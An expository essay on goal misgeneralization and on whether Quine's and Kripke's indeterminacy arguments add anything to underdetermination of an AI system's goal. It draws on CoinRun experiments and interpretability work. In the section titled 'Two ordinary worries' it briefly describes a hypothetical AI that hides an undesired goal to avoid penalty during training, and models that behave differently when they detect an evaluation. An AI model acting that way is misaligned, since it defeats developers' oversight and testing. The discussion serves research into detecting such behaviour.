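# Does semantic indeterminacy add anything to underdetermination in AI alignment?

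## Missing evidence and missing facts about an AI system's goal

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers want them to pursue. One persistent difficulty is that a system can do well on everything its designers set it during training and then pursue something else in new situations. Researchers usually attribute this to a lack of evidence, since the training record fits several goals and nobody can tell from it which one the system has. Some philosophers and researchers think that in some cases there may be no fact about which goal the system has, so more evidence would not help. They disagree about whether this would make any practical difference to alignment.

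### Policies, rewards and goals

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the network in an environment, such as a video game, and scores the results with a number called the reward. It then changes the weights slightly so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When the developers stop training, the weights no longer change, and the trained network is a policy, a function from what the system observes to what it does.

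The training distribution is the range of situations that the system meets in training and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the same for the situations it meets in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AI weather reporter. The temperatures in its training reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, but it later gets reports from hotter countries, with an average of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. A reading above 25°C would appear in about one in 700 of the training reports and about one in ten of the later ones. Situations unlike those met in training are called "out of distribution", and most of the worry is about them.

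The reward is a signal for adjusting weights, and a finished system may never receive it again. Saying that the system has a goal is therefore a further claim, which can be stronger or weaker. On a modest reading, it means that the system behaves as if it were pursuing something. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, without requiring a theory of what goes on in a bear's head.

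Other writers require more for a system to have a goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats a goal as the counterpart of a desire, a state directed at some way for the world to be, such as winning this game of chess. This standard is still low, since Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees. Researchers can therefore discuss goals without first deciding whether machines have minds. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in asking whether language models have desires. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by contrast, argues that networks do not directly encode goals, because very different sets of weights can realize the same goal.

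The content of a goal is what the system aims for, and small differences in it can matter a great deal. Chalmers points out that a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles competently.

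The designers wanted the system to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so, so reaching the coin was the intended objective. The behavioral objective, the goal an observer infers from what the system does, looks like reaching the right-hand end. When a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers trained it for, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

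### A ladder of facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a textbook example of underdetermination in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. A friend who knows only this can rule out six oranges, but cannot tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. There is a fact about what the shopper bought, and looking in the bag would settle it.

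Hamlet's blood group, by comparison, is indeterminate. Shakespeare wrote no line that settles it and nothing else could, so there is no fact to find, rather than a fact whose records are lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* similarly distinguishes meanings that are hard to discover from the absence of any determinate meaning to discover. W. V. O. Quine argued that determinate meaning is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Saul Kripke's related puzzle about rules extends to desires as well as words.

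To apply the distinction to AI systems, it helps to sort the facts about a system into three rungs, each of which includes the one before:

1. The bottom rung holds the system's behavior in training.
2. The middle rung holds its behavior on every possible input.
3. The top rung holds all of that behavior plus the network's internals, its history and its surroundings.

The upper part of the ladder follows an old division in philosophy. As Chalmers tells it, Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter could work out about a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone, while David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. Chalmers adds a version for computers, which for a neural network starts from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with whatever is relevant in its environment. Lewis's interpreter was imaginary because nobody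 knows that much about a human brain, but developers can come much closer to knowing it about an AI system.

A claim about a system's goal is underdetermined at a rung if rival claims fit everything on that rung but something on a higher rung distinguishes between them. The claim is indeterminate if rival claims still fit everything on the top rung.

In CoinRun, the bottom rung leaves at least three candidates: reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand end, and reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues write the inference from behavior to goal as an application of Bayes's rule. The probability of a goal R given a stretch of behavior τ is proportional to the probability of τ for an agent with that goal, times the plausibility of R beforehand:

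P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

If two goals make the training behavior equally probable, observing that behavior doesn't change the odds between them. Friedl and colleagues define a stricter notion, goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals when exactly the same policies are best for both on every training distribution. The definition concerns ideal policies, which real agents only approximate, but it specifies when training would fail to distinguish between two goals.

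When the coin is moved away from the right-hand end, the two goals require different moves. The middle rung therefore separates them, and the agent's behavior in training underdetermined its goal. Other pairs of goals are harder to separate. CoinRun agents receive only pixels. Suppose one agent pursues the coin in the game and another pursues coin-like patches of pixels on the screen. The same image could come from a real coin or a picture of one, and the two agents might well make the same move for every image they could be shown. If so, the middle rung cannot separate them, and determining which goal an agent has requires the top rung.

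It is an open question how many rivals the top rung rules out, because that depends on what gives an internal state its content, and philosophers have no complete theory of that. Chalmers groups the existing theories around two ideas, information and use. Theories based on information hold that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, perhaps in the conditions under which the system learned. History and surroundings matter on this view, so an agent that always trained with real coins in the level might count as pursuing coins. Theories based on use hold that a state's content depends on the behavior and further processing it drives. Chalmers notes that these theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave many indeterminacies.

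The answer may also differ between pairs of candidate goals. It could be a fact that an agent pursues the coin and not the wall, even though there is no fact about whether it pursues the coin or the coin-like patch. Anyone who says that a system's goal is indeterminate therefore needs to say which goals it is indeterminate between, and any danger depends heavily on which goals those are.

The top rung is a list of facts, whether or not anyone has measured them. A developer who has never looked at a network's weights lacks evidence, and so does one who has the weights on disk but cannot make sense of them. Evidence that nobody could ever get still counts as missing evidence, not as a missing fact. The definition assumes that either the physical facts settle which goal a system has or there is nothing to settle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a parallel assumption about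 meaning to Quine. Someone who thinks that having a particular goal is a basic fact beyond everything on the ladder will reject the assumption and say that the surviving rivals show only how hard that fact can be to detect.

People easily conflate the two problems. An essay in Scientific American argues that, whatever goals developers program into language models, they can never know whether the models have learned "misaligned" interpretations of those goals until the models misbehave. Taken literally, this claim describes an especially severe case of missing evidence, although "never know" sounds like a claim about the top rung. If later misbehavior would reveal which interpretation a model had learned, then the rival interpretations lead to different behavior, and the middle rung already separates them.

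### Two ordinary worries and the remaining question

Before training, developers want to know which policy it will produce. Rewarding the right things does not guarantee the right policy. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical, highly capable systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has an undesired goal but knows that its designers will penalize it if the goal shows. Both behave identically in training, so training that rewards only intended behavior could produce either. The same problem can arise without deception. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with faults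 too subtle for the engineer to catch.

This is a question about cause and effect, and experiments can help answer it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and color in small mazes. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they used some of the pairings to fit a single score for every object. In about 90 percent of the held-out pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often. Nothing in the training required the agents to be that consistent. The result comes from a toy setting, but it suggests that behavior outside the training distribution has a structure that researchers can learn to predict.

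After training, the weights completely fix the network's policy, and the problem is now finding out what that policy is. Brown and Young's agents take in images of 128 by 128 pixels. With the usual 256 levels for each of three colors, there are more than 10^118,000 possible images, so nobody can test a policy on all of them.

Testing a sample can mislead even when the tester knows the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one turns out for ordinary patients. Suppose it is then used on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that the AI might have absorbed. Both predict the same results for ordinary patients, but they disagree about the new ones. Under one model, the first treatment scores 0.8 on average and the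 second 0.2. Under the other, the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.8. An observer who has seen only ordinary patients cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose for the new ones. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, to get the highest average score, so the uncertainty comes entirely from what the AI believes.

Some current models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review. Such a model can pass every test its developers run and still behave differently once customers have it.

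Both worries are about getting from the bottom rung to the middle one. Both would remain if every AI system had a goal with perfectly definite content, and neither gives any reason to think that facts are missing. Indeterminacy, if it exists, would remain even after both worries were resolved. Rival accounts of the goal that survive the top rung have by definition survived the middle one too, so they agree about everything the system would do on any input. The question is then whether anything that matters for safety depends on what survives the top rung.

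A deflationist says semantic indeterminacy adds nothing to underdetermination, because a system can do harm only through its behavior, and rival accounts of its goal that predict all the same behavior also predict all the same harm. An opponent thinks it does add something, because nobody ever observes all of a system's behavior, and people who use its goal to predict what it will do next rely on there being a fact about what that goal is.

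## Quine, Chomsky and Kripke on whether there is a fact to find

Decades before the CoinRun experiments, philosophers of language had a version of this dispute, over whether all the facts about a speaker settle what the speaker's words mean. W. V. O. Quine argued from 1960 on that they do not. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Quine had mistaken an ordinary shortage of evidence for the absence of any fact about meaning. In 1982 Saul Kripke offered a separate argument that no fact settles what a speaker means, even if we allow more kinds of fact than Quine did.

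### The rabbit and the rival manuals

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the speaker says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl, so the guess seems right.

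A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, such as an ear, so the same answers support this guess equally well. A translator can't decide between the guesses by pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If gavagai means a whole rabbit, the answer should be yes. The second translator can also expect a yes, even though an ear and a foot are different parts, by taking the speaker's expression for "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

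There is a general recipe for making such rivals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains. Choose a function f that pairs each physical object with a different one, for example with all of space and time outside it. Let every name that stood for x now stand for f(x), and replace every predicate P with a predicate P* such that:

P*(f(x)) is true exactly when P(x) is true

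The two changes cancel out. "Fido is a dog" is now about everything except Fido, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. The same goes for every other sentence, so nothing the speaker says can reveal which reading is right. Quine called this a trivial proof that reference is indeterminate. This indeterminacy is fairly harmless, because each sentence as a whole keeps the same import.

Quine's bolder claim was about whole sentences. A translation manual pairs the sentences of one language with sentences of another. Quine held that two manuals could fit everything a speaker says or is disposed to say and still conflict over countless sentences. A sentence might even come out true under one manual and false under the other. Grigoriev, in *Meaning as Hypothesis*, quotes Quine as saying that such manuals "have missed nothing". Since dispositions include responses to questions nobody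 asks, this claim already covers the speaker's equivalent of the middle rung, behavior on every possible input.

Quine accepted that people can translate, and that they sensibly choose the manual that makes conversation run smoothly. He denied that a manual chosen this way is the only correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim about whole sentences has no examples, except perhaps very artificial ones, and that Quine later called it a "conjecture".

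### More than a shortage of evidence

Critics kept attacking the rabbit example, and Quine complained in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970) that it had become too central. Quine said the main argument starts from physics. Every sentence that can report an observable event can be combined with every date and place, whether or not anyone was there to look. Quine thought that even a complete list of the true combinations would not determine physical theory, because two theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still agree with everything on the list.

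Now suppose we accept theory A and meet a foreign physicist whose language we have to translate from scratch. We can match the physicist's observation reports with our own. The only test for a translation of the theoretical sentences is whether it fits those reports. Since A and B fit the same reports, we can translate the physicist as believing A or as believing B. New data would not help, because A and B would both fit it. Questioning the physicist would not help either, because the answers would be in the language we are trying to translate. If both translations are about equally simple, we will use whichever one we find first.

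This is why Quine called the indeterminacy of translation "additional" to the underdetermination of physics. When we accept A, we take a position on what the physical facts are, but we can still translate the physicist either way. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* makes the contrast precise. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same distributions of fundamental physical states. Rival theories in physics can be empirically equivalent without being physically equivalent, in which case something in the world makes one of them false. Quine thought that rival translation manuals were physically equivalent too. If, as his physicalism assumes, only physical facts could make one manual right, then no fact does.

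The argument supports indeterminacy of translation only as far as physics is underdetermined by observation. Quine conceded that someone who thinks only the most speculative physics is underdetermined need accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. He himself thought the underdetermination extends to ordinary traits of ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points to a weakness in the argument. A translation manual presumably has to preserve the links between sentences, such as how likely a person who accepts one is to accept another, as well as the links between sentences and observations. It is unclear whether two conflicting manuals could each preserve both.

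### Chomsky's objection and what followed

In 1969 Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines theory in every science. Nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, so he saw no reason to conclude it about meanings. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, makes the same point and adds that indeterminacy is even less believable for minds than for physics, because people also have a first-person view of what they mean.

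Quine replied that Chomsky had "missed" the distinction between indeterminacy and underdetermination rather than dismissed it. Translators lack evidence just as physicists do, but Quine thought translators would still be free to choose between translations after physicists had settled everything they could.

This reply needs more than Quine's argument provides. At most, the argument shows that rival manuals fit all of a speaker's dispositions to speak. To show that the manuals are physically equivalent, Quine also has to assume that nothing else about the speaker bears on what the words mean. He says so in a passage that Grigoriev quotes, but someone who thinks that brain organization helps to fix meaning, as Chomsky's approach to language suggests, has no reason to agree. Taylor (2016), in *Quine on matters of fact*, argues that even if every premise is granted, Quine's arguments establish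 something strictly weaker than the absence of a fact in Quine's own sense. The dissertation *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) similarly finds that the decisive arguments come from Quine's behaviorism rather than his physicalism.

Quine anticipated the appeal to the brain. He wrote that it is reasonable to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction that people can phrase in everyday talk about minds. This warning is fair, but it does not show that the difference between believing A and believing B is merely one of phrasing.

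Several philosophers have tried to find where the argument moves from missing evidence to missing facts. Following Friedman's *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation* (1975), Grigoriev separates the claim that translators cannot tell which manual is right from the claim that no manual is uniquely right. In *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy* (1974), Martin and Smith point out that the second claim does not follow logically from the first. The absence of a fact might be the best explanation of why nobody can tell, but the same reasoning would count against atoms, since Quine thought that physics was also underdetermined. Martin and Smith conclude that if the case for meanings is weaker than the case for atoms, it is because meanings explain less.

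George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, defends the step by appealing to what Quine thought claims about reference mean. Quine took "Smith's word refers to rabbits" to mean only that a good manual pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". So if two manuals both do everything a good manual should, there is no further fact for either to get right or wrong. If the claim instead reported a hidden natural relation between a word and some animals, Quine would have had to call it merely underdetermined. This defence makes Quine consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that reference is a relation in the world.

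Peterson (1984), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, presents the dispute as a series of replies. Critics accept Quine's thesis but call it harmless, since it is only scientific underdetermination applied to linguistics. Quine's defenders answer that science has facts to be right about and semantics does not. The critics say that there are such facts and that linguists study them. The defenders reply that linguistics itself often appeals to "meanings" and is therefore suspect too. Each side is then relying on something the other has already rejected. Peterson thinks the critics should have compared semantic indeterminacy with the indeterminacies in quantum mechanics. That comparison is imperfect because, as McGinn observes in *Indeterminacy*, physicists who say that a particle has no definite position do not doubt what the word "position" means, while Quine assumes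 that rabbits and rabbit parts really are different things.

Other critics attacked Quine's contrast between translation and physics. In 1972 Richard Rorty asked what a "fact of the matter" was supposed to add. As Grigoriev reports it, one could say with Rorty that even in physics, a matter of fact is little more than something people have a rational procedure for agreeing on. Translators have such procedures too. According to Bilgrami's *Comment on Rorty* (1998), Rorty found Quine's contrast inconsistent and was disappointed that Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted it.

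Roger Gibson, a Quine scholar, made a more specific charge in 1986. It concerned two complete theories of the world that fit all the same observations but contradict each other. Quine had said that only one is true, and had also said that both are. If only one is true, something that no observation could ever reveal makes the other false, which is awkward for an empiricist. If both are true, physics has no unique right answer either, and the contrast with translation disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that Quine went back and forth on this. In a reply to Gibson, he finally decided that only our own theory counts as true. This preserves the contrast with translation but leaves Quine with the first problem Gibson raised.

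The dispute so far has mostly treated indeterminacy as all or nothing. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that it comes in degrees, in an interesting sense, and suspects that the degree is low. He distinguishes large-scale indeterminacy, where acceptable translations differ radically, from indeterminacy in fine detail. For example, two people's sentences about reindeer might match in every clear case but differ slightly over which borderline animals count. Meaning could therefore be determinate on the large scale but indeterminate in such details.

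Even Quine accepted something like this about beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the state of a person's nervous system makes most statements about what that person believes true or false. He made an exception for cases such as belief in the essential nobility of man, where nothing in a person's behavior or nervous system might distinguish real belief from lip service.

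### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, begins with arithmetic. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

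If so, you should answer 5 if you want to go on using the word as you always have. Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. Even if you learned a general rule for adding, rather than a list of sums, you learned that rule in words, and the skeptic can reinterpret those words in the same way.

Most commentators think the skeptic's argument is about whether any fact determines what you meant, not how you know what you meant, although Hannah Ginsborg defends a reading on which it is about knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the skeptic allows you perfect memory and access to every fact about your behavior and your mind that could be relevant. If one of those facts made it true that you meant plus, you would be able to cite it. You can't, so the skeptic concludes that there is no such fact. The conclusion also applies to what you mean now, since today's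 use of the word will soon be past use.

The skeptic therefore allows the widest range of facts. Quine counted only dispositions to speak, but Kripke also considers mental images, distinctive feelings, and a machine whose operations embody addition. He argues that none of these settles whether someone meant plus, and he rejects the suggestion that plus is the more likely hypothesis because it is simpler.

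The most popular answer is that you mean plus because you are disposed to give the sum. Kripke raises three problems for it:

- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The skeptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and your dispositions then fit both functions.
- Dispositions include errors. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets it wrong. If dispositions fix meaning, Smith means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct.
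- Dispositions concern what you would answer, whereas what you mean by "plus" seems to determine what you should answer.

Simon Blackburn tried to solve the problem of finiteness by comparing people with a glass. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Perhaps you are similarly disposed to give answers to sums that you will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to do the largest sums. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but that doesn't mean you have the potential to be world champion.

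Jared Warren accounts for errors by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when a person is sober, rested and clearheaded. On this view, you mean plus if you nearly always give the sum in such conditions. Critics reply that being likely to give the sum doesn't make the sum the correct answer. A clearheaded person who meant quus might keep giving sums by mistake. Ruling this out seems to require assuming that the person means plus, which the theory was supposed to explain.

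David Lewis instead answered the skeptic by arguing that when a word's use fits more than one meaning, the word has the more natural one. He thought adding was more natural than quadding because adding goes on as before, while quadding switches to something else when the numbers get big. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties in the world and mathematical functions.

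Non-reductionists hold that you do mean plus by "+", and that this is a basic fact, or at least one that nobody can explain without already using the notion of meaning. Kripke called this view desperate because it leaves the nature of the fact mysterious. Non-reductionists answer that he never showed that every fact about meaning must rest on facts of another kind.

Kripke found the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". He proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we can properly say someone means plus when their answers agree with the community's often enough, even though no further fact makes it so.

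### From speakers to trained networks

Developers can test a trained network on as many inputs as they like, inspect its weights, and record each step of its computation. Testing reduces ordinary underdetermination, but it does not answer Quine or Kripke, because both already grant complete knowledge of behavior.

Applying Quine's argument to a network's goal requires claiming either that the weights have no bearing on the goal or that rival goals fit both the weights and the behavior equally well. The first claim is hard to defend, because two networks could produce the same behavior through different internal steps, and a developer could reasonably treat those steps as evidence about what each one is pursuing. The easy examples of the second are trivial. The recipe that swaps Fido for everything except Fido could also swap the coin in CoinRun for everything except the coin, and no designer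 would care about the difference. A worrying case would need goals that differ in a way that matters, as two translation manuals do when they disagree about whether a sentence is true. No natural example of this exists for human languages, so anyone who claims to have found one in a network has to produce it.

Chomsky's side would need to show that something inside the network favors one goal over its rivals, without assuming what the internal states represent. A researcher who labels a pattern of activity "coin" has already interpreted it. Martin and Smith's test also applies, so attributing a goal to the network should explain something that a plain description of its policy does not.

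Having the weights is not enough to answer Kripke, because his argument already allows for facts about internal mechanisms. Finiteness is less of a problem for an agent that receives images of a fixed size, since it has only finitely many possible inputs, whereas addition has no largest case. A quus-like alternative to the agent's goal that differed only on inputs it could never receive would not change its behavior. The problem returns if the goal is about something beyond the inputs, such as coins rather than images of coins.

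The problem of error applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Suppose that an agent misses the coin in one level out of twenty. It may be pursuing the coin and sometimes failing, or pursuing something else and always succeeding, just as Smith may be adding badly or doing something else perfectly. The weights produce both the hits and the misses, and nothing in them marks the misses as mistakes. To diagnose goal misgeneralization, researchers need some way to tell failed pursuit of one goal from successful pursuit of another, since the diagnosis requires that the system still be competent.

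Kripke's point about what a speaker *should* answer has less force when applied to a network's goals. On the modest reading of goals, a network only behaves as if it were pursuing something, and it need not be obliged to succeed. A skeptic about a network's goals could therefore drop this point and rely on the problem of error.

Lewis's reply to Kripke would also need a ranking of goals by naturalness that makes sense for networks, whose concepts may not match ours. A non-reductionist could reply that it is a basic fact that a network has a certain goal, but then even a complete understanding of the weights might not reveal that fact.

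## What the CoinRun experiments rule out and what they leave open

The CoinRun experiments show that ordinary testing can settle a good deal about a network's goal before anyone needs to consider Quine's or Kripke's arguments about meaning. Langosco and colleagues started with several goals that explained their agent's training behavior equally well and looked for tests that would distinguish between them. Other researchers later took some of the tests further. The agents were small networks playing simple video games, far less capable than current AI systems, but they are still the standard example. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a governance framework for advanced AI, refers to "the classic CoinRun experiment".

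### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. A program generates an almost endless supply of levels. A level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Since the coin was always next to the right-hand wall and getting it ended the level, training never showed the agents what came afterwards. At least four kinds of goal would have earned full marks on these levels:

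- reaching the coin
- moving right
- getting to the right-hand wall
- a mixture, such as moving right with a weak attraction to coins

The agent regularly ran past the coin when it was moved elsewhere, which rules out the coin as its main goal. This behavior doesn't show whether the goal was to move right or to reach the wall, because an agent with either goal would run to the end.

The test doesn't rule out a mixture either. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end hit the visible coin more often than that. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have affected their behavior, which could reflect a weak attraction to it or some other side effect.

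In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be luck, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. That explanation works less well for the invisible-coin baseline, which was meant to isolate the effect of ignoring the coin.

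Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. An agent with even a weak attraction to coins should turn around there, since it can't go any further right. This is good evidence against a simple mixture in which the agent adds a large value for going right to a small one for coins. It is weaker evidence against an attraction that only works when the coin is close to the agent's path.

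A proprietary method used unrewarded play on the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. For comparison, an agent trained on the average of the two, a deliberate mixture, got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the coin, the resulting agent got it in 71.70 percent. One bit of human feedback was enough to choose between the candidates once the method had separated them.

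Langosco and colleagues had found another remedy that required only a small change to training. They trained a series of new agents with the coin placed randomly in some fraction of the training levels. Moving it in just 2 percent of levels greatly increased how often the agents went for the coin in the test, and moving it more often helped further. The other 98 percent of levels were as ambiguous as before. Because these were new agents, their success doesn't show which goal the original agent had. It shows that the ambiguity in the training levels was easy to remove, but not why training favored "right" while the ambiguity lasted.

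### A wall the agent could walk through

Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the test results fit a goal of reaching a tall, left-facing wall as well as they fit a goal of moving right. To tell the two goals apart, they built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there, or come back after overshooting, while one that wanted to move right should have carried on.

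The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going. Langosco and colleagues conclude that its behavior fits "move right" and not "move to the wall". An agent that kept going less than about 97 percent of the time would be unlikely to do so in all 114 cases.

| Candidate goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Run to the end | Go to the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
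| Be at the wall | Run to the end | Run to the end | Stop at the wall or come back |
| Touch the wall once | Run to the end | Run to the end | No prediction after the wall |
| Move right | Run to the end | Run to the end | Go through and keep going |
| *What the agent did* | *Ran to the end* | *Usually ran to the end* | *Went through every time* |

The row for the goal of touching the wall once is hard to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues define the agent's apparent goal similarly, as a reward the agent gets when it first reaches the right of the level. An agent with that goal has achieved it once it gets there, so nothing it does next counts as success or failure. It might keep going right only because it was never trained to stop. A better test would be a level with a tall wall close by on the left and open ground to the right.

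"Move right" is itself ambiguous. The agent might be trying to get as far right as possible, or it might move right whenever nothing is in the way. A level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end would distinguish these goals. Both gaps are ordinary gaps in the evidence, because the rival goals lead to different moves in levels that somebody could build.

### An actor and a critic that disagree

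The agent has a shared network that processes the image, an actor that chooses moves, and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor and critic both take the shared network's output as input. During training, the learning algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine whether a move turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic.

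Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and compared the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The agent then walked through the wall to places where the estimate was lower.

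The actor goes right, the critic assigns high value to the wall, and neither depends much on the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that this kind of mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned to value exactly the right thing.

On one view, an agent like this has only one goal, moving right, and the critic has no goal because its output is a forecast. In training, the wall came into view shortly before every reward, so a high estimate near the wall was a reasonable prediction, but the same forecast fails in unfamiliar levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect the policy and the critic to rely on different features. It argues that predicting value accurately requires features beyond those an agent needs to choose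 good moves across many levels, including coincidental ones.

But the critic is also the only part that ranks situations as better or worse, which is much of what people expect a desire to do. It would also affect behavior if the researchers switched learning back on in the levels with the permeable wall. Walking through the wall would lower the critic's estimate, so the algorithm would train the actor to stay put, at least until the critic's estimates changed as well. The critic therefore matters for predicting what the agent will learn next, but not for predicting what the finished agent will do.

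Whether the agent's goal is in the actor or the critic is a better candidate for indeterminacy than whether the goal is the coin or the wall. Even if we knew every move the actor would make and every number the critic would produce, it isn't obvious what fact would settle the question. If a goal is whatever inside the system causes its behavior, then the finished agent's goal is in the actor. That rule is sensible, but it gives a different answer for the same network while it is still learning.

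### Coins seen from inside the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already analyzed a different CoinRun agent using attribution, a method that divides the critic's estimate among the things in the image that raised or lowered it. In a middle layer of the network, they found a pattern of activity that responded to coins, and coins usually raised the estimate. This seems to contradict the finding that the coin made no difference to the critic.

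The CoinRun researchers ran this published network on levels with the coin moved, and it ignored the coin, as their own network had. When they applied the same attribution method to these levels, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the published network was trained on an older version of the game that looks slightly different.

Hilton and colleagues offer a simple model of how attribution can mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should go up by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. On training levels, the totals would be about the same. A particular network's weights still determine how it divides the credit, and showing it a coin without a wall would help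 reveal the division.

The label "coin" is harder to settle. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall raised the critic's estimate from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step. Hilton and colleagues say that the network mistook the shape for a coin. But one could also say that the pattern of activity detects yellowish curves next to walls and worked correctly, which is Kripke's problem of error in a real network. The same pattern also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's speed, so "coin" is at best a summary of what usually activates it.

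Hilton and colleagues showed that some of their labels were useful. They edited the weights to remove the pattern they had labeled "buzzsaw", one of the game's obstacles, and deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37 percent of levels to 12.76 percent. Other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited agent died on them in 32.20 percent of levels, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The experiment shows that the pattern helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but it can't show whether the pattern stands for buzzsaws or for the patches of pixels they produce, because removing it would have the same effect either way.

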